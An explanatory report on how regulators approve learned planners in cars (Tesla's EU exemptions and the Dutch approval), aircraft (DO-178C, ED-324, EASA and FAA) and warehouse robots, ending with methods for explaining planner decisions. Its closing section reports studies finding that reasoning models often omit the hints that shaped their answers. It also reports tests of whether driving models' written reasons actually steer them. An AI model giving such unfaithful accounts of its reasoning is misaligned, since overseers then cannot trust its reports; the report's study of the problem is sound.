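| Exemption | Tesla's most specific evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres on motorways without asking for hands on the wheel, if a camera can monitor the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions in lane changes |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions in lane changes |
| Start manoeuvres even if the driver seems distracted or is receiving a warning | An attention warning preceded only 2.5% of lane changes |
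| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | Speed at or below the median of surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases |

The percentage reductions compare cars using the system with Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

Tesla's general argument is weaker than its specific complaints. A car with a learned planner can still obey a numerical limit. A few lines of code after the network could cap the speed, slow the car before a bend or postpone a lane change until the driver looks up. SafetyNet applied similar hand-written checks to a learned planner in 2021. The exemptions are not specific to learning either. A hand-engineered planner that corners at 3.5 m/s² would break the same rule. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, points out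 that Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving, so a company can need this kind of exemption for reasons other than a learned trajectory.

Each exemption should be judged by whether the limit makes driving worse. Tesla has a reasonable case on cornering. Sideways acceleration is v²/r, so a limit of 3 m/s² restricts a car to about 24 km/h on a bend with a 15-metre radius. People often corner faster, and a driver behind may not expect the car to slow down so much.

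The evidence on distraction is less convincing. In the North American study, 2.5% of the system's 513 million lane changes, or about 13 million, came shortly after an attention warning. The small share means that this situation is uncommon, but it doesn't show that changing lanes then is safe. Tesla also reports that drivers of its European engineering vehicles made at least one relevant check, such as looking in a mirror, in over 90% of lane changes. But these engineering drivers probably paid more attention than customers would.

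### The objection about speed limits

The request to exceed speed limits is the hardest to defend. Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European cases in which the system drove faster than the detected limit. The system drove faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle in only about one of them. This is evidence that the system keeps pace with traffic, but those vehicles may have been speeding too.

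A fairly small difference in speed can have serious consequences. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one from 50 km/h and the other from 60, the second is still travelling at about 33 km/h where the first stops. It would hit hard a pedestrian whom the first car would not have reached. Driving much more slowly than other traffic on a motorway is also risky, so there may be a case for some flexibility there, but that case is much weaker on a street with people crossing.

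The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, opens its *Q&A* (2026) on Tesla's application with a picture of the system exceeding a speed limit. The behaviour resembles the rolling stops in Urmson's criticism of imitation. A speed limit is among the easiest rules to enforce in ordinary code if the car detects it correctly. Tesla is therefore asking regulators to approve a driving policy, and this request has little to do with how hard it is to write down good driving.

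### Tesla's data and its caveats

Tesla's main evidence comes from almost two billion miles driven with the system in 2025. The rate of major collisions was lower than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, by 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets.

Tesla compared driving on the same class of road and in the same period. But it could not use its fleet data to adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it acknowledges that these could affect when drivers choose to use the system. It therefore describes the results as associations, not as estimates of the system's causal effect.

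An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose major collisions occur once per million miles in good weather and three times per million in rain, whoever is driving. People use the system for trips that are 95% in good weather, while manual driving is 70% in good weather. The rates are then

    with the system: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.1 per million miles
    manual: 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 = 1.6 per million miles

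The system appears to cut collisions by 31% even though it has no effect. A difference of this size could account for most of the 40% reduction on local streets, but only a considerably larger one could explain the 69% reduction on arterial roads.

Even with perfect adjustment, the figures would still measure the network and a supervising driver together. Tesla argues that the system should not be judged solely by how it executes manoeuvres, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the safety design. That is fair for an assistance system, but it also means that the collision rates cannot show how often the planner would crash alone, so they should not be used as evidence for driverless operation.

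The European evidence is smaller but more relevant. Tesla's engineering fleet, again with trained people ready to intervene, drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. On roundabouts the pass rate was 98.9%, or roughly 77 failures in 6,974 tests. The tests recorded weather and time of day, which partly addresses the confounding, but tests on fixed routes cannot show how often difficult situations arise elsewhere.

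### The Dutch approval and the EU vote

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that lasted more than 18 months. The authority carried out over 1,000 test runs of its own and spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It checked how Tesla collected its data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. The assessment included data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe with the system.

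RDW compared European test cars that used the system to recent European Teslas without it. RDW states that the American and European software versions are not comparable. If so, Tesla's two billion miles are mostly evidence about a different product, a problem the Dutch comparison avoids. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison, because RDW withholds some of the information as commercially sensitive.

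The Netherlands granted provisional type approval to a driver assistance system on 10 April 2026. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, called the system safer than other driver assistance systems in its announcement and "at least as safe" in a later explanation. Both times it gave continuous monitoring of the driver as the reason. RDW tested the driving extensively, but its public argument for the system's safety depends on the driver rather than on any findings about the planner's internal workings.

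RDW changed Tesla's required reporting from yearly to monthly. In its explanation after a parliamentary debate on 16 June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. RDW does not define "relevant", and 24 million km is far too little to measure a death rate.

Other countries could recognise the Dutch approval individually. *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), in the French enthusiast magazine Tesla Mag, counts eleven that had done so by 19 November, most recently Italy. Together with the Netherlands, they have 28.6% of the EU's population. EU-wide approval requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 states and 62.4%, just short of both thresholds.

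By early December 2026, two meetings of the responsible EU committee had passed without a vote. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the next meeting to 15 December. The agenda allows for a vote but does not guarantee one. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed Tesla must make further safety-related changes before an EU-wide approval. According to the German website ecomento, a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. The system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, is much closer to what the approval permits than the old one, Full Self-Driving, and ecomento reports that Tesla changed it because of regulators' concerns.

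### China, the United States and Britain

China voted for the UN's global regulation and is writing a more detailed national version. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds provisions to suit the Chinese system. More detailed provisions would probably leave assessors less discretion and could make it easier for developers to tune a planner to the requirements.

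In the United States, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and the country's vote for the UN regulation did not change that. NHTSA plans tests of behavioural competencies and is updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. The guidance's 15 potential chapters include safety cases, work zones, behavioural competencies and the behaviour of a car after a crash. None is specifically about how a manufacturer should build a planner. A rule on post-crash behaviour would apply to the situation in which Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, whether the decision to pull over came from hand-written code or a learned network.

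Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company is responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat is largely protected from prosecution for its driving while it is in self-driving mode. The Act also makes it an offence to give false safety information or withhold it, which matters for any approval based on a safety case, as Cruise's meetings with regulators showed.

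### Who judges design, behaviour and process

| Rules | Design | Behaviour | Manufacturer's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of June 2026 | Evidence in the safety case; no prescribed technology | Simulation, track and road tests; human-driver benchmark | Audited safety management; monitoring after sale |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Documents on architecture and logic in the 2021 draft | Tests for a limited domain | Safety management; monitoring after sale |
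| UN Regulation No. 171, driver assistance | Functional safety assessment | Limits on manoeuvres, cornering and speed | Regular reporting |
| EU Article 39 exemption | No readable planner required | Safety at least equal to the existing rules | Monthly reports in Tesla's case |
| United States | No official approval before sale | Planned competency tests; recalls | Voluntary guidance |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | No required type of planner | Safe and legal driving | Legal duties on the responsible company |

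The newer rules for self-driving vehicles focus mainly on process and behaviour. Design matters most in the older functional safety assessments, where authorities also have the least guidance on AI. A manufacturer with a hand-engineered planner may find these assessments easier, because the assessor already knows how to review requirements, code and tests. But no regime in the table requires such a planner for approval, and RDW has approved a system built around a neural network.

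That precedent covers a car with a supervising driver. For a car without one, the UN rules permit a learned planner in principle, but Regulation No. 185 has yet to take effect, and it won't be clear how much evidence authorities demand until the first approvals. They may well ask for an independent checker or a narrow operational design domain before they accept an end-to-end model. An assessor would make that demand after judging a particular safety case, and the manufacturer could meet it by adding a checker or restricting the routes, without replacing the planner.

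## Approval of aircraft and industrial robots

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, comes close to requiring readable code, whereas the road rules do not require a readable planner. Under DO-178C, developers write down what airborne software must do, break that into detailed requirements and trace the code back to them. Makers of industrial robots mostly avoid having to certify the planner, because a small certified system stops the machine when someone gets too close.

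### The DO-178C objectives that a network cannot meet

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A, the most critical, and 26 at level D. A trained network can meet many of these objectives as written, because developers can keep its weights under version control, test its outputs against the top-level requirements and review the ordinary code that does the arithmetic.

The first difficulty is with the detailed requirements, which must be complete enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. For a conventional version, engineers might write the requirement "interpolate fuel flow linearly between table entries". Engineers don't write requirements like this for a network, because training sets the weights directly.

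Structural coverage fails for another reason. In ordinary software, code that the tests never reach may produce unintended behaviour. But every input to a neural network passes through the whole network, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. That leaves no unreached code to investigate, even if the network has learned something dangerous.

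At level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tracing from source code to detailed requirements. A neural network at this level can therefore avoid much of the difficulty of certification.

### The replacement process in draft ED-324

A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing a standard to fill the gap, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It treats one or more trained models, together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, as a single "machine learning constituent". For the altitude adviser, the steps would look roughly like this:

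| Step | What developers produce | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The aircraft weights, winds and temperatures to cover, and the largest allowed error | Whether the requirements are correct and complete |
| Data | Example flights with the correct altitude for each, split into training, validation and test sets | Whether the data are accurate and cover the required conditions |
| Training | A trained and tuned network | Its errors on test data that training did not use |
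| Model description | The exact structure, weights and data processing | Whether the description matches the trained network |
| Implementation | Software for the aircraft's computer, developed under DO-178C | Whether the installed network performs as well as the trained one |

DO-178C can still apply to the last step, implementing the model in code, because the model description can serve as the detailed requirement. A programmer can implement the description without further information, and a reviewer can trace the code to it. Nobody can trace the weights back to the system's purpose, so evidence about data and measured performance must replace that link.

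The check on the installed network matters because training and flight use different computers. If the training computer stores weights as 32-bit numbers and the avionics store them in 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 can take only 256 values in flight, about 0.008 apart. When two altitudes score almost equally, this rounding can change which one the network recommends. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers have to make this check after integration, because testing the software or hardware separately cannot show whether the network still performs as it did in training.

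The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December.

Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for functions above level C, which covers failures that would noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload but are not likely to kill someone. An imitation planner could fall within these limits if its mistakes had modest consequences, but a planner trained by reinforcement learning could not. EUROCAE's analysis of what reinforcement learning systems would need is due in mid-2027.

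### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term learning assurance for the work that gives adequate confidence in a trained model. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model meets its requirements, and that it handles new inputs and small disturbances. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a two-year research project on how to do this in practice.

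One of EASA's objectives requires a numerical bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data. The simplest such bound, for n independent test cases, is

    true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. If the altitude adviser errs in 1% of 10,000 test cases and δ is 0.01, the second term is 1.5%, so its true error rate is at most 2.5%. Reducing that term to 0.1% would take about 2.3 million cases. The cases also have to come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Even then, the bound is about an average, so the network could be wrong every time in one rare kind of weather.

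For now, EASA accepts only supervised learning done before the system enters service, and it accepts no learned components at levels A or B. Developers also cannot apply less rigour to a learned component on the grounds that it is only one part of a larger system.

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing general requirements for trustworthy AI. A second proposal will connect these to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards these specific requirements. Until they exist, EASA can set special conditions for individual applicants.

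EASA's guidance has gone further than its rules. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the human user. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 acts under their oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention. A planner that flies an aircraft without a pilot would be at Level 3. EASA first addressed Level 3 and reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August.

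The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule than EASA's. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the association as calling "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how they reach decisions. EASA requires explanations but also allows models that nobody fully understands, as long as developers add measures to control the remaining risk.

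### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. An applicant proposes what evidence it will provide for a learned component, and the FAA and the applicant record their agreement in an issue paper. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing safety processes wherever they are adequate. It acknowledges that those processes rely on a designer being able to explain every aspect of a design, which is not possible for a trained network.

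According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on the finished model. The agency wants requirements and evidence for measurable properties, such as the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and what happens outside the intended conditions. This objection is sensible, because a sound process is not enough evidence about a particular network. Waymo's approval process had a good record before the company used it to approve the release that drove on past school buses. But evidence about the process also seems necessary, because tests of the finished model depend on test data, and an assessor needs to know how developers collected those data.

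If the two agencies do not align their requirements, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which have an interest in avoiding that, but the cost of certifying twice could also delay systems that make flying safer.

### Networks that keep learning in service

EASA's proposal does not permit a certified system to learn during operation, but developers can retrain it on the ground and release the new version through a documented change process. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, from "learning" AI, which adapts in use. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that adaptation could weaken a system's original safety profile. The FAA suggests that learning systems may need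 new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, likewise expects adaptive systems in safety functions to bring "significant certification challenges". An approval applies to a specific version of the software. If each aircraft in a fleet of 100 adjusted its own weights, the fleet would soon be running 100 untested versions. Hand-written software that tunes its own parameters in flight raises a similar problem, even though a person can read its code.

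### What airborne networks may decide

Collins's altitude adviser has gone furthest through the FAA's process. Its network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The adviser is classified as level D because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to climb. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out what evidence Collins can use to show compliance. This sets a precedent for systems that give advice, but not for systems that control an aircraft.

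*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system at level A, the most stringent assurance level. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown. Neural networks use the images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. Conventional software in the flight management system and autopilot then chooses the movement and steers. A wrong estimate could still send the aircraft off the runway, so the networks need level A evidence.

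Paul and colleagues organise that evidence around three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to standards such as DO-178C. Intent means the stated requirements describe what people need. Correctness means the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything else the system does causes no unacceptable harm. For the runway networks, this would include showing that they do not identify a line of tyre marks as the centre line. The innocuity argument therefore has to serve the purpose that structural coverage serves for ordinary code. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

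Neither network chooses a trajectory. ACAS X, the approved collision-avoidance system whose decisions came from an optimizer, is a closer precedent for a planner, but its approved form contains no neural network. Developers of a learned planner that steers an aircraft would probably have to assign the critical safety requirements to a conventional monitor and backup. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this kind of runtime assurance among other methods, and still calls for new standards and certification processes.

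### A warehouse robot that stops for people

Factories and warehouses already rely on this kind of separation. For example, a wheeled robot that carries shelves around a warehouse falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. It requires the function that detects people to reach performance level d under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems on machinery. Level d corresponds to a dangerous failure rate between one per ten million hours and one per million hours.

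A laser scanner near the floor sweeps a horizontal plane around the robot. Engineers programme the scanner with a protective field, an area where nothing should appear while the robot is moving. If the scanner detects a leg there, its safety outputs switch off. A safety controller then cuts power to the drive motors, and springs close the brakes. These parts typically have two channels, so that one fault does not disable the stop.

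The planner plays no part in the safety stop. The stop works the same way whether the planner is A*, a state machine or a neural network, even if it has planned a path through the person. An assessor can therefore examine the scanner, safety controller and brakes without reviewing the planner's code. Scanner manufacturers usually have the scanner certified as a component, so robot makers who buy one get much of the safety evidence with it.

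Engineers have to make the field long enough for the robot to stop:

    field length = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate) + allowances

Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s. The scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond and the controller and brakes another 0.2, so the robot covers 0.45 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes 0.75 metres. The engineers add 0.1 metres for measurement error and 0.15 because a foot sticks out in front of the leg that the scanner detects. The total is 1.45 metres. At other speeds, the result is:

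| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Field length with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.09 m | 0.03 m | 0.37 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.33 m | 0.88 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | 1.45 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.33 m | 2.18 m |

A field for 2 m/s would stop the robot constantly in narrow aisles, so the scanner switches to shorter fields at lower speeds. If the planner could select the 0.37-metre field at 1.5 m/s, the robot would hit people it had detected, so the safety system measures the speed itself and selects the field. It may also need the steering angle, because a turning robot sweeps through space beside a field that points straight ahead.

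The braking rate needs as much care as the scanner. If a heavy load or a dusty floor halves that rate, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, and a scanner field of 1.45 metres is too short.

### What the scanner leaves to the planner

The calculation assumes that the person is standing still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that engineers use for scanners on fixed machines, would meet it about half a second after entering the field, while it was still moving at about 1.2 m/s. Many robots therefore start slowing down when someone enters a larger warning field, and use lights or sounds to alert people. A planner that keeps the robot away from people also helps, but it does not count towards the certified stop.

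The scanner also covers only one plane, so it can miss a person leaning over from a workbench or a shelf that sticks out above that plane. The robot might also drop its load in a sudden turn or drive off a loading dock. The risk assessment for the whole machine has to cover these hazards, with further safety functions where necessary. If engineers rely on the planner to keep the robot away from the edge of the dock, the planner becomes part of a safety function, and its design then matters to the assessor.

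This separation works well because the robot is slow, needs little room and is usually safe when stationary. A car at 50 km/h needs over 20 metres to brake to a stop, even at a fairly hard 4.5 m/s².

### Machines that are dangerous without power

A legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a 1.7-metre humanoid robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Cutting the power when a person comes close could therefore injure that person.

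IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts power immediately. Categories 1 and 2 bring the machine to rest under control, after which Category 1 cuts power and Category 2 leaves it on. A legged robot could use Category 1 to kneel or sit down before losing power, but its balance controller, joint motors and tilt sensors would have to work throughout the stop. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which puts a learned component inside the safety function. The warehouse design avoids this.

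Since 2025, ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, including robots that balance on wheels. A study group at the engineering association IEEE examined what standards for humanoids should cover and identified stability as one of the main gaps. Early warehouse deployments avoided the risk of a robot falling on someone by keeping people out of the area where it worked. A fence or light curtain can then stop the robot while a person is still too far away for it to fall on them.

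Robot arms are easier to deal with because their joints usually have brakes that close when power fails, so the arm holds its position. The gripper may still drop its load, since an electromagnet releases a steel plate as soon as the current stops. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots (current edition 2025), requires designers to prevent a loss of power from causing a dangerous release, which they can do with a spring-loaded gripper or a permanent magnet. Stopping can also leave a person pinned between the arm and a table, so people need a way to move the arm without its motors.

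An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by braking or cutting the power. AVweb's *Phenom 300EV Earns Triple Certification* describes a business jet with Garmin's emergency landing system, which a passenger can activate if the pilot is incapacitated. The system selects an airport and runway, tells air traffic control what the aircraft will do, flies the approach, lands and stops. American, European and Brazilian authorities have certified the jet. This fallback is itself a fairly elaborate planner, although its task is easier because it can use any suitable runway instead of having to reach the intended destination.

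### Learned safety functions in machinery

Replacing the scanner with a camera and a neural network that distinguishes people from pallets could let the warehouse robot pass close to pallets while stopping for people. The network would also have to meet performance level d, which corresponds roughly to safety integrity level 2 in IEC 61508.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The entry covers only programs that correct faults, not all neural networks, and developers can still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it to the assessor. However, the edition provides no method for justifying a detector trained to recognize people. The draft third edition allows some learned software, but the developer would still have to show that suitable methods exist for checking the detector.

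The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must involve an independent body (a notified body) for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine.

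A learned planner behind a certified scanner would normally fall outside this category, because the scanner ensures the safety function. The camera network is harder to classify. It clearly evolves if it keeps learning in the warehouse, but if its weights never change after sale, a manufacturer could argue that it is not self-evolving, even though it is about as difficult to check. The same question applies to a legged robot's learned balance controller whenever a safe stop depends on it.

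The regulation allows learning in service but restricts what the learning may change. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its safety software must record data about safety-related decisions and keep them for a year so that authorities can check compliance.

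## What explanations contribute to a safety case

The records that the Machinery Regulation requires may show what a robot did but not why. A faithful explanation would give the real reason. Developers can now explain learned planners in many ways, and some driving models generate written reasons as they drive. The value of these explanations to a safety case depends on who uses them and whether anyone can check that they are right.

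### Who needs an explanation

Different people need explanations to answer different questions:

| Person | Question | Evidence that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What should we change? | Changing the suspected cause removes the fault |
| Assessor | Do the tests cover whatever affects the planner's choice? | The explanation correctly predicts behaviour in new scenes |
| Operator during use | Should I rely on the system or take over? | In trials, operators who see the explanation intervene at better times |
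| Accident investigator | What led to this outcome? | Replaying the recorded inputs reproduces the output, and removing the suspected cause changes it |
| Public | Why did someone get hurt, and could it happen again? | Someone independent of the company confirms the cause and the repair |

A developer can spend a day studying the scores a planner gave to rejected trajectories, while a safety driver may have two seconds to decide whether to brake. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning proposes five attributes for explanations given to people using a system in operation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It also notes that a warning about a malfunction will not increase a user's trust, nor should it. Passengers' reports that they trust a car more after reading its explanations are therefore poor evidence that the explanations are correct.

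### Duties to record and duties to explain

EASA's non-binding guidance contains some of the most detailed official objectives on explanation. Applicants should list who needs explanations besides end users, such as engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, and describe what each group needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. Applicants should then document their methods, which can explain either the whole model or a single output. The system should also indicate how confident it is in its outputs and monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain.

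The same guidance calls explainability "impractical" without learning assurance, so explanations can supplement performance evidence but not replace it. By September 2026, EASA was saying the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", which leaves applicants and authorities to agree on how much is enough.

A separate objective is that a recorder should start automatically and store enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. On an aircraft, the recorder's memory should also survive a crash. A manufacturer could meet most of this objective with a good recorder and no explanation method.

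The EU's AI Act also separates the two duties. It requires the high-risk systems it covers directly to keep automatic logs and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, for example about credit or employment. Cars and aircraft remain under vehicle and aviation law, but the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules there. EASA's proposal on trustworthy AI responds to those requirements, which do not include the right to an individual explanation. A pedestrian hit by an automated car therefore could not use the Act to demand an explanation of the planner's decision.

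ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes ways to meet different people's needs for explanation throughout a system's life. It can help a developer choose an explanation method, but following it does not prove that a particular explanation is faithful.

A complete recording is usually more useful to an accident investigator than an explanation the car produced at the time, because the investigator can replay the recording with a suspected cause removed. The replay requires the original images, the exact version of the network, anything the network had stored from earlier moments and, for a planner that refines random noise into a trajectory, the random numbers it used. Storage need not be an obstacle, since eight cameras that each produce ten 1 MB images a second fill only 2.4 GB in 30 seconds.

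### Five explanations of one braking decision

Suppose a car with an end-to-end planner slows from 40 km/h to 20 km/h as it approaches a stopped van. The van's hazard lights are on, and a pedestrian is standing beside it. The developers want to know whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or for the lights.

An importance map colours the parts of the camera image that most affect the output. A simple version calculates, for each pixel,

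    importance = |change in braking / small change in the pixel|

If the pedestrian's pixels have high values in a saliency map, small changes to those pixels would noticeably change the braking. But the map does not show what the car would do if the pedestrian were absent, because removing her would change thousands of pixels by large amounts.

A counterfactual tests that directly by editing the scene and running the planner again. The developers may need several edits, as these invented results for three planners show:

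| Scene | Brakes only for the pedestrian | Brakes only for the lights | Brakes for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Pedestrian removed | 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Lights off | 2 m/s² | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| Pedestrian removed and lights off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developers remove only the pedestrian from an image and the planner still brakes, they cannot tell whether it ignores her and brakes for another cue in the scene, or would brake for either one. The edited image also has to look real, because the planner may react to her shadow if it remains.

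Concept-based methods examine a network's internal values. Developers collect these values for, say, 500 scenes with a pedestrian beside a van and 500 without, then find the direction in which the two sets differ. Next they calculate whether moving the values in that direction increases braking, because a network can represent a pedestrian without using that information to brake. The result can still mislead if most of the pedestrian scenes also contained a crossing, since the direction may then partly represent crossings.

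Readable intermediate outputs might include a detected pedestrian and a 30% chance that she steps out. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, describes how Aurora would investigate a truck that fails to move at a green light. Engineers check whether the system missed the light, misread its colour, wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a faulty decision. They can then repair and retest the part that failed.

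Bagnell argues that checking each prediction separately also takes far less data. If five predictions each have ten relevant conditions, there are 50 conditions to test separately but 100,000 combinations. However, separate tests can miss problems that arise only in combination, such as a lorry hiding the light just as another driver behaves oddly. Bagnell also acknowledges that these explanations are limited, because engineers can question a statistical model only to a certain depth, just as a person may be able to say "I thought the light was red" without knowing why they thought so.

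The last method is written reasoning, such as "Slow down for the pedestrian beside the van." People can read it without training, and it answers the developers' question directly, but it may be wrong.

### Early checks of importance maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested importance maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which should change any map that depends on what the network has learned. Simple gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same. These mostly traced edges in the image, so they could outline a pedestrian convincingly even for a network that had learned nothing about pedestrians.

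A year later, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked most important and retrained the network without them. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if those pixels mattered. For several common methods, it dropped no more than when the researchers removed random pixels.

Some methods did better, so importance maps may still be useful. Given these results, though, an assessor should ask which method produced a map and what checks it has passed.

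### Whether written reasoning determines the driving

Research on general language models gave early reasons for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *RFEval* (2026) found that accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful.

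In a driving model, the text and the trajectory can agree even if neither influences the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models produce both from the same visual features. Agreement scores cannot show whether one influences the other. For example, *dVLM-AD* (2025) reports nearly 99% consistency between the objects its model identifies and the model's explanation, but this does not show that the explanation determines the driving.

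*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether a model's text influences its driving by replacing the text and leaving everything else unchanged. It first tested ORION, a research model trained in the CARLA simulator, whose text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. While ORION drove along an empty road, the researchers replaced its text with text that had accompanied braking. ORION then planned to travel 0.44 metres less on average over the next three seconds. The reduction was 0.43 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense and 0.85 metres when they repeated the single word "depicts", so the text affected the driving regardless of its meaning.

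NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning. When the inserted text described a car that was not there, the model slowed down, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a similar pattern on recordings of real drives. They edited each model's text and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning. The distances in the right-hand column are average changes in the planned trajectory:

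| Model | Nguyen and colleagues, simulation | Manalu and colleagues, recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Nonsense has the same effect as coherent text | Rewriting the decision has no more effect than a paraphrase |
| AutoVLA | – | Deleting the text (0.67 m) has more effect than rewriting the decision (0.26 m) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Effects 3 to 5 times weaker than in Alpamayo 1.5 | Rewriting the decision: 0.48 m |
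| Alpamayo 1.5 | An invented obstacle slows the car | Rewriting the decision: 0.64 m |

The public version of Alpamayo-R1 lacks the reinforcement learning stage that Alpamayo 1.5 has, which probably explains why the newer model follows its text more closely.

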